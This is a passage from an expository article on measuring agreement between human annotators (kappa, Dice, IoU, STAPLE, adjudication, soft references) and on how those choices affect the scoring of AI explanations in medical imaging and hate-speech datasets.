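For the rare finding, each annotator says yes to 6 patches. Chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.113. It exceeds chance by 0.033, which gives a kappa of 0.033/0.113 = 0.29. For the common finding, each annotator says yes to 50 patches, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84.

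Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two examiners looked at dogs' eyes and judged whether the dogs should breed. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but both said no for only one of those 53, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data to balance the agreements between yes and no, keeping the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

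The low kappa at least partly reflects real disagreement. For the rare finding in the table, at least one annotator said yes to ten patches, but both said yes to only two of them. That is poor agreement for anyone who wants to know where the finding is, and the 92% agreement rate does not show it.

For the rare finding, Dice is (2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 8) = 0.33, which leaves out the 90 joint no answers. Between two annotators, Dice is the same as the positive agreement that Li and colleagues reported for labels on chest X-rays, also called positive specific agreement. It estimates the probability that one annotator marks a patch if the other does. The same measure for no answers is 180/188, or 0.96. Observed agreement averages the two, weighted by how often the annotators say yes and no, so empty patches get 94% of the weight (0.06 × 0.33 + 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.92).

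Kappa over patches or pixels also depends on how much background the image includes. Suppose the annotators make exactly the same marks, but somebody crops the image or adds a margin:

| Patches in the image | Observed agreement | Kappa | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Here kappa rises as the finding gets rarer because each extra patch adds an agreement, whereas the observed agreement stayed the same in the comparison of rare and common findings. *F-measure* (2025) shows that, in general, kappa approaches Dice as the number of joint "no" answers grows. Kappa may therefore be almost the same as Dice over a whole scan but far lower over a tight crop of the same scan.

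When annotators mark passages in a text, there may be no definite number of passages that both left unmarked. *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020) uses positive agreement for this reason, as its annotators could select passages of any length. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) makes the same choice for a dataset in which two annotators marked news passages that might exploit readers' cognitive biases. It uses Dice over words for the passages, and kappa for whether each of the 50 articles contained a given type of passage.

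Two of their kappas were low for different reasons. One annotator found appeals to popularity in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50 articles, but kappa was only 0.23, and the counts imply that they had only one article in common. For passages that dwell on the negative, one annotator chose 24 articles and the other 11, and kappa was 0.47. That is the highest kappa possible with those totals, so all 11 articles must have been among the 24. One annotator had a lower threshold, but the two did not contradict each other about which articles were worst. A reader can see this only if the researchers report how often each annotator said yes.

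Dice, however, does not correct for chance agreement. If two annotators each mark 6% of the patches at random, their expected Dice is about 0.06, which is small enough to neglect. If they each mark half of the patches at random, it is about 0.5. A Dice of 0.6 is therefore good evidence of agreement on a small nodule but weak evidence on a region that fills half the image.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* objects that Dice gives about 0.5, rather than zero, when there is neither agreement nor disagreement, and suggests rescaling it to 2 × Dice − 1. But on the rescaled measure, random marking scores zero only if the annotators mark half of the image. If they mark 6%, it scores −0.88. Reporting how much of the image the annotators marked is more useful than rescaling.

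### Small and thin regions

Overlap measures suit small regions because they leave out the background, but the same error at the border costs a small region more, as in the earlier example of two squares outlined a pixel too far out. The shape of the region matters as well. Suppose one radiologist outlines a circle of radius r, and another draws the outline a distance e further out all the way round. The smaller circle lies entirely inside the larger one, so

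IoU = πr² / π(r + e)² = (r / (r + e))²

The table gives the results when e is 1 millimetre, and includes a thin strip like one that fluid or thickened lining might form along the chest wall.

| Smaller outline | Area | IoU | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, radius 4 mm | 50 mm² | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Circle, radius 20 mm | 1,257 mm² | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Circle, radius 11.3 mm | 400 mm² | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Strip, 4 mm by 100 mm | 400 mm² | 0.65 | 0.79 |

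The disputed area is roughly the length of the border times 1 millimetre. Doubling a circle's radius doubles its border but quadruples its area, so the same 1-millimetre error lowers a larger circle's IoU less. The strip has the same area as the circle of radius 11.3 millimetres but nearly three times as much border, so its IoU is almost as low as the smallest circle's.

Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, found the same effect in photographs. Two annotators' outlines of a fridge differed by about the same distance as their outlines of a wing. The fridge was more than 100 times larger, and the IoU between its two outlines was 0.97, against 0.81 for the wing. They also cite earlier evidence that two people's outlines of an object rarely differ by more than 1% of the image's diagonal, whatever the object's size. That pattern may not hold for medical images, since a large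 tumour can have a much vaguer border than a small one.

Their alternative, Boundary IoU, compares only the parts of each region that lie within a fixed distance of its edge. The fridge then scores 0.87, while the smaller wing still scores 0.81. The measure makes the two objects more comparable by reducing the large object's advantage.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends treating very small structures as objects to detect, using a lower IoU threshold to count them as found, and adding a border measure if the reference is noisy. Border measures have problems too. For instance, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that a single stray pixel can determine the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the other outline. They also advise against reporting Dice and IoU as if they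 were separate evidence.

A low IoU between radiologists on small nodules does not necessarily mean that they drew carelessly. The average IoU over all findings depends mostly on how many of them are small, and researchers can avoid this by reporting agreement separately for each size.

### The dispute over adjusted kappas

Some researchers adjust kappa to deal with the prevalence problem. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is the fair-coin version, 2pₒ − 1. In the table of 100 patches, it is 0.84 for both the rare and the common finding.

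The argument for adjusted kappa is that ordinary kappa can exaggerate differences between datasets. Kowalska and colleagues' two examiners had a kappa of 0.18 for left eyes and 0.91 for right eyes, although nothing suggests that left eyes are so much harder to judge. Their observed agreement was 88% for left eyes and 98% for right eyes, and the adjusted kappas are 0.77 and 0.96. Li and colleagues chose adjusted kappas because many of their labels were rare, and ordinary kappa tends to be lower for rare labels even when readers seldom disagree.

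Critics of the adjustment argue that it removes information and adds none. Vanbelle and colleagues note that the adjusted value is only observed agreement on another scale, and that observed agreement is easier to interpret. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* recommends reporting the adjusted value alongside Cohen's kappa, not instead of it, because the adjusted value ignores real differences in prevalence and assumes that the annotators say yes equally often. Defenders of ordinary kappa also argue that it should be low when nearly all cases are alike, since the ratings then do little to distinguish them.

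Li and colleagues' own results support the critics. One of their six radiologists labelled one X-ray "tuberculosis", and the other five never used the label. The adjusted kappa for that label is 0.99, but the positive agreement is 0.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another replacement, AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that Gwet blames the paradox on kappa's formula for chance agreement, and that AC1 uses one that cannot exceed 0.5. For two annotators and yes-or-no answers, this formula is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average rate of saying yes. AC1 is then 0.91 for the rare finding and 0.84 for the common one, so it ranks the annotators who shared 2 of 10 marked patches above those who shared 46 of 54. Vanbelle and colleagues cite the more basic objection that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that the annotators disagree by chance, not that they agree.

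For explanations, the critics of PABAK and AC1 have the better case. The question is usually whether annotators mark the same evidence, and both statistics can be high even when the annotators never do. Positive agreement, reported with how often each annotator says yes, measures this more directly.

### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Many studies translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values of zero or less are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary but, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, recommended them as a useful guideline for practitioners. The shared labels give readers a starting point for interpreting kappa, since few know whether a value of 0.5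 is high.

Vanbelle and colleagues advise against scales that describe levels of agreement with terms such as "almost perfect". How much agreement is enough depends on what is at stake, so the same terms cannot suit both a fitness tracker and a cancer diagnosis. Researchers also apply the scale to statistics it was not designed for. Li and colleagues used it for adjusted kappas, which makes agreement on tuberculosis "almost perfect" even though no two radiologists gave that label to the same X-ray.

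Labels such as "moderate" also don't show how uncertain the estimate is. Cohen's kappa generalised to the five obstetricians is 0.45, or "moderate", but with only 20 recordings its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.67, which covers "fair", "moderate" and "substantial". Kappa also depends on prevalence, so the same 92% agreement over 100 patches is "fair" for the rare finding and "almost perfect" for the common one.

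As James notes, overlap scores have no standard scale because they depend so heavily on the task. A Dice of 0.5 between radiologists can't be judged without knowing the size of the regions. The score and its confidence interval are more informative than a label such as "good", and the most useful benchmark for an explanation is how well people do on the same task.

### Comparing people with explanations

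Human agreement and an explanation's score are comparable only if they use the same measure, the same cases and the same kind of reference. A kappa of 0.6 between radiologists doesn't show whether a saliency map with an IoU of 0.4 is good. Even if both are measured with IoU, the cases have to match. If researchers measured human agreement on masses with a radius of 20 millimetres and tested the map on nodules with a radius of 4 millimetres, outlines with a radius 1 millimetre too large would give the humans an IoU of 0.91 and the map 0.64.

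It is easy to overlook whether the explanation and the annotators are scored against the same kind of reference. Suppose three annotators each judge 80% of patches correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of patches. Their majority vote is right on 89.6%, because it cancels some of their mistakes. An explanation that is also right on 80% of patches, with independent mistakes, would agree with the vote on 74%. It would seem to beat the annotators by six points, although it is only as accurate as each of them. Compared with one annotator at a time, it would score 68%, the same as they do with each other.

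In BAIT, the human and model scores use the same measures and articles but different references. On finding the right passages, the two annotators scored 0.50 against each other, while the best language model scored 0.22 against a final version that a third person settled. Fettach and De Bie did not score the annotators against the final version because it was built from the annotators' own labels. The final version may have raised the models' scores if it removed some of the annotators' mistakes, or lowered them if the third person applied different criteria. Scoring each model against each annotator separately would make the model and human scores comparable.

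## How can several annotations be merged into one reference?

Researchers often score an explanation against a consensus reference, a single set of marks made from several annotations. They can make this reference by counting marks, weighting the annotators with a statistical model, or asking the annotators to discuss their differences. These methods can produce very different references from the same annotations.

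### Counting marks

The simplest methods count how many annotators marked each pixel. A union keeps every pixel that anyone marked, an intersection keeps only those that everyone marked, and a majority vote keeps those that more than half marked. In the toy X-ray with ten cells, radiologist A outlined cells 5 to 8, B outlined 3 to 6 and C outlined 2 to 8. The saliency map was strongest in cell 4 and covered cells 4 to 6 at a threshold of 0.5.

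| Reference | Cells | IoU with the map | Strongest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 2–8 | 0.43 | hit |
| Majority vote | 3–8 | 0.50 | hit |
| Intersection | 5–6 | 0.67 | miss |

Unions and intersections become more vulnerable to individual annotators' mistakes as the number of annotators grows. If each annotator independently has a 5% chance of wrongly marking a given patch, a union of three annotators includes it 14% of the time and a union of ten includes it 40% of the time. If each independently has a 90% chance of correctly marking a patch, an intersection of three leaves it out 27% of the time and an intersection of ten leaves it out 65% of the time.

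A union also favours explanations that highlight too much. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers to keep their saliency maps inside the union of all the boxes radiologists drew on an image. One of their scores is the share of the map's strongest pixels that fall inside this union. Adding another radiologist's boxes can never lower that score, even if the boxes are wrong.

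A majority vote among three annotators can correct one person's mistake. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the vote is right 89.6% of the time. This is the sum of the cases where all three are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) and those where exactly two are right (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%).

Shared mistakes reduce this gain. If all three annotators are wrong about the same 20% of images, the vote is right on 80%, the same as each annotator alone. If 10% of images mislead everyone and the remaining mistakes are independent, the vote is right on 86.9%, and adding annotators cannot raise that above 90%.

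In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three ophthalmologists graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Measured against a reference that three retina specialists had agreed on, they individually detected 75.2%, 74.9% and 76.4% of moderate or worse cases. Their majority vote detected 83.8%, close to the 84.9% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Their mistakes therefore overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict, although this comparison cannot reveal mistakes they shared with the specialists.

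In *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)*, Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues (2023) list other weaknesses of voting. An even number of annotators can tie. Annotators vote on each pixel separately, so the merged region can have ragged edges or stray pixels. A careless annotator's vote counts as much as a careful one's.

### Weighting the annotators

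It would be better to give accurate annotators more weight, but measuring their accuracy seems to require the right answers, which nobody has. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates both together. For yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

1. Guess the answer to each case, for example from the share of annotators who said yes.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and estimate how often each annotator says yes when the answer is yes (sensitivity) and no when it is no (specificity). A case with a 70% chance of being a yes counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no. Estimate how common yes is in the same way.
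3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of yes for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 starts with the odds that the answer is yes before anyone has looked at the case. Each yes from an annotator multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each no multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first. Reader A, who is right 90% of the time, says yes. Readers B and C, who are each right 60% of the time, say no. A majority vote gives no, but the odds of yes are

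(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

which is a probability of 0.8. One accurate reader outweighs two who are only slightly better than chance.

In practice, the method has to estimate how accurate each annotator is. Suppose three readers, A, B and C, judge 100 cases. All three agree on 52, A alone disagrees on 8, B alone on 20 and C alone on 20. For simplicity, assume that yes and no are equally common and that each reader is equally accurate on both. The first guess for each case is the majority vote.

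| Round | A's estimated accuracy | B's and C's estimated accuracy | Probability that A is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.0% | 80.0% | 0.42 |
| Second | 91.9% | 76.4% | 0.52 |
| Final | 99.2% | 72.4% | 0.95 |

By the second round, the method slightly favours A's answer over the vote, and by the end it strongly favours A's answer. This is because A agrees with B and with C on 72 cases each, while B and C agree with each other on only 60. If A were no better than B and C, these numbers should be about the same.

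The method can only estimate accuracy from agreement, so it assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If B and C had learned the same wrong rule from the same teacher, they would agree more often and the method would overestimate the accuracy of both. It also needs at least three annotators unless there is other information about their accuracy, because when two annotators disagree, either could be wrong.

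### STAPLE

STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation), published by Warfield, Zou and Wells in 2004, applies the same idea to outlined regions. It produced some of the Gleason grades that the prostate pathologists saw. It treats each pixel as a case. An annotator's sensitivity is the share of the true region that they marked, and their specificity is the share of the background that they left unmarked. STAPLE estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the true region, and the researcher chooses a threshold to turn these probabilities into a region.

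That threshold varies between studies. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* uses 0.95, and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* uses 0.999. A higher threshold can make the reference smaller.

The amount of background in the image can matter even more. Suppose a lesion covers 20 pixels, and each of three annotators marks 16 of them and 4 pixels outside the lesion. The table shows the probability that a pixel belongs to the lesion if one annotator marked it and two did not. The prior is the probability before looking at anyone's marks.

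| Image | Specificity | Prior | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop with 20 background pixels | 0.80 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Full image with 2,000 background pixels | 0.998 | 50% | 0.94 |
| Full image with 2,000 background pixels | 0.998 | 1% | 0.14 |

In the full image, the annotators seem almost never to mark background by mistake, so a single mark becomes strong evidence. A low prior can cancel this effect. Hamzaoui and colleagues prove that a version of STAPLE without a prior approaches the union of all the outlines as the background grows. They recommend that researchers at least report the area of the image on which they ran the algorithm. However, *Improved Estimation of Cardiac Function Parameters*, which used STAPLE to merge automated outlines of the heart's left ventricle, reports that the results did not depend on the size of the background.

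*When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) tested STAPLE on synthetic images, where the true region is known. With three simulated annotators, the result was identical to the union of their annotations. With ten or more, it was almost the same as keeping every pixel that about a third of the annotators had marked. Van Leemput and Sabuncu showed mathematically in 2014 that STAPLE often reduces to such a threshold. In these cases, STAPLE adds little to a simple count, and its cutoff is lower than a majority.

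STAPLE did especially badly on small regions. With five annotators and a region that filled 5% of the image, its result had a Dice score of 0.28 against the true region, compared with 0.84 for a majority vote. At 0.5% of the image, the scores were 0.05 and 0.56. One possible explanation is that the algorithm has too few pixels from which to estimate sensitivity and tends towards marking nothing. But the scores would also fit marking too much. For the 5% region, a reference that contained the whole region plus about a quarter of the background would also have a Dice score of roughly 0.28.

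The result can also depend on where the algorithm starts. With three or five annotators, He found that the best and worst of 20 starts differed by about 0.54 in Dice score. However, He varied the starts by changing the prior, which the original version of STAPLE keeps fixed, so some of this spread may come from different assumptions about the lesion's size.

He recommends a majority vote for up to ten annotators and advises against STAPLE for regions that fill less than 10% of the image. This is sensible advice for small lesions, but the size of the effect could differ with real doctors. The simulated annotators drew the region slightly too large or too small, as people do, but then flipped individual pixels at random across the whole image, which a person drawing an outline would not do.

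### Discussing the disagreements

Annotators can also settle their disagreements by discussion, which researchers call adjudication. In the two-phase reading in LIDC-IDRI, by contrast, radiologists saw one another's marks but did not have to agree.

The three retina specialists in Krause and colleagues' study first graded every photograph for retinopathy independently on a five-step scale, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Discussion changed the majority grade for 113 of the 1,813 photographs, and the new grade was more severe in 97 of these. A majority vote on the first grades would have identified 185 (88.1%) of the 210 cases that the specialists judged moderate or worse after discussion. It would have classified 22 of the 25 missed cases as having no retinopathy.

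Discussion can help because early signs of the disease are tiny and easy to miss. If one specialist notices a bulge in a small blood vessel and two don't, a vote discards the observation, but in a discussion that specialist can point it out to the others. In their discussions, the specialists also found that dust on the lens had misled some of them and that they had drawn the boundaries between grades differently.

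The choice of reference affected how well the researchers' AI models scored. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of moderate or worse disease above a randomly chosen milder or healthy one.

| Model | Majority vote | Adjudicated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
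| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The models rank in the same order with either reference, but the improvement from the original to the final model is 0.034 with the vote and 0.044 with the adjudicated reference. If the adjudicated grades are more accurate, the vote overstated the original model's performance and understated the improvement.

Krause and colleagues conclude that adjudication is more rigorous, and their account of missed lesions and dust supports this. But the 88.1% doesn't measure the vote's accuracy against an independent truth, because the same three specialists produced both sets of grades. The study also concerns grades rather than borders. When people disagree about where a blurred border lies, there may be no overlooked detail to point out, and discussion might only produce a compromise.

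### When discussion cannot settle the answer

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studies a dataset in which dermatologists listed possible diagnoses for photographs of skin, choosing from 419 conditions. In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels.

The usual method for merging such lists gives a dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. If tied conditions each get the full weight, hemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.3, so the reference is hemangioma. One AI model's three best guesses included hemangioma but not melanoma, so they would count as correct against this reference.

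Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to draw 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions, then averaged the AI model's score over them. In this case, the AI model's guesses included the most probable condition in 70% of the draws, or 52% with a different statistical model. A second AI model, which had listed both conditions, scored 100% with the first statistical model and 99% with the other.

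The top diagnosis was uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases in the dataset, and an AI model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. The ranking of four AI models also changed when Stutz and colleagues required the models to match the whole set of the two or three most probable conditions. These results depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. They could not determine the right level of trust, so they reported results for a range of levels.

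Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to mistakes. Annotators cannot recover information missing from a photograph by discussing it, so an adjudicated label for these cases would look more certain than it is.

Merged labels can also make an AI system seem more reliable than it is. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), also by Stutz and colleagues, examined systems that give a list of diagnoses designed to contain the right one 72% of the time. When the researchers set the length of the lists using voted labels, the lists fell short of that target by 10% on average, judged against the experts' own annotations.

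### Keeping only the agreed cases

Some researchers avoid merging by testing only on cases where all the annotators agree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) supports this approach by arguing that when the reference is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. Researchers would learn little from such cases about which model is better.

But annotators can agree by luck. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, give a way to estimate how often this happens. They assume that annotators always agree on easy cases and toss a coin on hard ones. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 cases. The 100 disagreements must all be hard cases. Two coin tosses match half of the time, so about 100 of the 900 agreed cases, or 11%, are probably hard too. The upper limit with 95% confidence is 13.8%,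 even though kappa is 0.8.

Adding annotators makes chance agreement rarer. If three annotators label hard cases by coin toss, all three match a quarter of the time. With the same 200 hard cases, about 50 therefore remain among 850 agreed cases, and the upper limit falls to 7.7%. Five coin tosses all match one time in 16. In an example where five annotators agree on 660 of 1,000 cases, the upper limit is 5%, although kappa is about 0.64. A dataset with a lower kappa can therefore contain a cleaner agreed subset.

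These limits are too optimistic if annotators make the same mistakes. If a lung scar looks like a nodule to every annotator, they will all agree on the wrong label, and the coin-toss model would treat the scar as an easy case.

Removing disputed cases also makes the test easier. In the toy X-ray, the three radiologists agree only that cells 5 and 6 belong to the effusion and that cells 1, 9 and 10 do not. On these five cells, the saliency map matches the reference perfectly, with an IoU of 1. But the filter removed every cell near the border, including the one where the map is strongest. A perfect score here means only that the map covers the core of the effusion and avoids the clear background.

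The cases that remain can also differ medically from those removed. Krause and colleagues found that annotators disagreed more about eyes with disease that needed referral, so keeping only agreed cases would remove a larger share of these eyes than of others. The effect would be worse in Haggenmüller and colleagues' melanoma study. Testing only on unanimous cases there would leave out 86% of the melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue, which are among the cases where a doctor might most want help.

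Filters unrelated to agreement can also change how difficult the cases are. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) kept only 78 of 318 cases because it could not reliably reconstruct each dermatologist's diagnoses for the rest. The dermatologists had been less confident and had agreed less on those 78 cases than on the other 240. Researchers should therefore report how the cases they kept differ from those they dropped, whatever the reason for the filter.

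Beigman Klebanov and Beigman defend testing on cases that annotators agree on because, in the study of language, a theory may not yet determine the right label for a hard case. They do not extend this argument to medicine, where they presume even the hardest case has a true diagnosis.

### Is there a single truth to recover?

Voting, STAPLE and adjudication all treat disagreement as an obstacle to finding one right answer. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in a position paper, *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, that every reference depends on people's choices about what to measure, which labels to offer and whom to ask. For example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was 74% accurate, and a new model was 92% accurate after researchers merged the types into five. The better set of labels depends on whether someone planning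 a rover landing needs the finer distinctions, and neither set is the true one. Högberg and colleagues recommend making several references for the same task and comparing the results.

Whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on what the annotators think, so a biopsy or years of follow-up can sometimes show which radiologist was right. Such evidence, when it exists, is a better reference for the diagnosis than a vote. However, pathologists have to interpret biopsies too, and the three breast specialists in Elmore and colleagues' study initially agreed on only 75% of the biopsies they reviewed. Doctors also usually biopsy only patients whose scans looked suspicious, so a reference based on biopsies leaves out many other patients.

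For explanations, outside evidence can settle some questions about location. A CT scan from the same day could show how far the fluid around a lung extends, and so which of three outlines on an X-ray is most accurate. But it couldn't show which part of the X-ray best supports the diagnosis. One radiologist might point to the dense fluid at the bottom and another to its curved upper edge, and both could be right.

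## When should the disagreement be kept in the score instead of merged away?

If two radiologists point to different evidence for the same effusion and both are right, a consensus reference can count one of them as wrong. Majority voting can also produce an empty reference. Suppose any one of three phrases is enough to show that a film review is negative, and each of three annotators marks a different one. No phrase has a majority, so every explanation scores zero.

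### Three ways to keep it

A researcher who wants to keep the disagreement can score the explanation against a soft reference, which records the share of annotators who marked each word or pixel. They can also score it against each annotator separately and report the spread, or check whether it matches at least one recognised view.

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab and asked annotators to highlight the words that made a post hateful or offensive. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows three annotators' highlights for one of these posts, which insults people who favour immigration.

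| Words | Highlighted by annotators | Soft reference | Majority reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | yes |
| illegal | 1 and 3 | 0.67 | yes |
| liberal | 1 and 2 | 0.67 | yes |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 2 | 0.33 | no |

They also show two models' explanations of the same post. The model trained on majority rationales gave a narrow explanation containing only the six majority words, while the model trained on soft references gave a broad one containing all nine words in the table. The scores are as follows.

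| Measure | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| IoU with the majority reference | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Soft Dice | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.035 |
| IoU with annotator 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| IoU with annotator 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| IoU with annotator 3 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Mean IoU with the three annotators | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Best IoU with any annotator | 1.00 | 0.89 |

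Soft Dice extends Dice to references with shares. If eᵢ is the explanation's score for word i, between 0 and 1, and sᵢ is the share of annotators who marked it, then

soft Dice = 2 Σ min(eᵢ, sᵢ) / (Σ eᵢ + Σ sᵢ)

The narrow explanation scores 2 × 5.33 / (6 + 6.33) = 0.86. No binary explanation can score higher on this post, so soft Dice still favours the majority's choice of words. Only a graded explanation that gives "idiot" a third of the weight of "immigration" can reach 1. Some researchers multiply eᵢ by sᵢ instead of taking the smaller of the two. With that formula, even an exact copy of this soft reference would score only 0.82, so a paper needs to state which formula it uses.

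The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how the explanation and the annotators divide their attention among the words. The researcher first divides each set of weights by its total, which gives two distributions p and q that each sum to 1. With mᵢ as the average of pᵢ and qᵢ,

divergence = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. Here it reverses the ranking. The narrow explanation gives no weight to three words that received 16% of the annotators' marks, and the divergence penalises this more than it penalises the broad explanation for giving the same words too much weight. Two reasonable soft measures can therefore rank the explanations differently. Dividing by the total also discards the proportion of annotators who marked each word, because nine words that everyone marked produce the same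 distribution as nine words that one person in three marked.

Separate scores show which annotator an explanation fits best. The broad explanation is closest to annotator 2, who called the post offensive, while the other two called it hate speech. The model that gave this explanation also called the post offensive. But annotator 2's highlights may not be reasons for annotator 2's own label, because Mathew and colleagues asked for highlights that justified the majority's label and could not always ask the people who had chosen the labels. The match is therefore not enough to conclude that the model reasons like annotator 2.

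The third approach suits cases where several reasons are each sufficient, like the three phrases in the film review. The IoU F1 of DeYoung and colleagues applies a similar rule to passages, since a predicted passage only has to match one in the reference. But the test gets easier to pass with each added annotator. If a poor explanation has an independent 20% chance of matching each annotator, it will match at least one of three 49% of the time and at least one of ten 89% of the time. Requiring a second person to accept a view before it counts would make the test harder to pass by luck.

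### Do softer references produce better explanations?

Muscato and colleagues tested whether models produce better explanations when trained on references that keep the disagreement. They used HateXplain, which is in English, and HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians in which two experts highlighted words. Krippendorff's alpha for the highlights was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese, and the mean IoU between annotators was 0.35 in English and 0.67 in Portuguese. For the labels, alpha was 0.42 in English and 0.75 in Portuguese.

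Researchers sometimes confuse agreement on the labels with agreement on the highlighted words. Mathew and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.46 for the labels, but *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) cites it as the figure for the highlighted words.

Muscato and colleagues compared two ways of training BERT, a language model from 2018, on human highlights. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) hides some of the highlights and trains the model to restore them, then trains it to classify posts. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) trains the model to classify posts and match its attention to the highlights at the same time. Attention is the weight a model gives each word when combining words, and the study used it as the explanation.

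They trained these models on majority rationales, on the union of all highlights, on randomly sampled words and on soft references. The relevant measures of plausibility are IoU F1, token F1 (Dice over words) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the results for SRA, including two training objectives for soft references.

| SRA trained on | English: IoU F1 | Token F1 | Area | Portuguese: IoU F1 | Token F1 | Area |
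|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft reference, "soft loss" | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
| Soft reference, KL divergence | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

SRA generally had higher plausibility than MRP, but MRP did better on the graded versions of word-deletion tests, which are meant to measure faithfulness.

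Across the ten English set-ups, the correlation between IoU F1 and the area was only 0.01, so the choice of measure can decide which method ranks higher. When MRP was trained on the union instead of the majority, its IoU F1 rose from 0.141 to 0.495, but its area fell from 0.745 to 0.239. However, ten set-ups are too few to show that the measures are unrelated, because even if the set-ups are treated as independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6. Token F1, which also measures overlap, had a correlation of 0.50 with the area. In Portuguese, the correlations with the area were 0.35 for IoU F1 and 0.65 for token F1.

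The paper defines IoU F1 in two ways. The appendix gives 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), which is the Dice coefficient and would make IoU F1 identical to token F1. The main text counts matches above an IoU threshold. The published IoU F1 and token F1 values differ, so the IoU F1 values probably use the main text's definition.

Muscato and colleagues classify the area under the precision-recall curve as a soft measure, but it is soft mainly in how it treats the explanation. In the main text, they describe it as measuring how well a model ranks rationale words above other words, which requires each word to be either in the human reference or out of it. In the appendix, they describe the reference as continuous but don't explain how to calculate precision and recall from continuous values.

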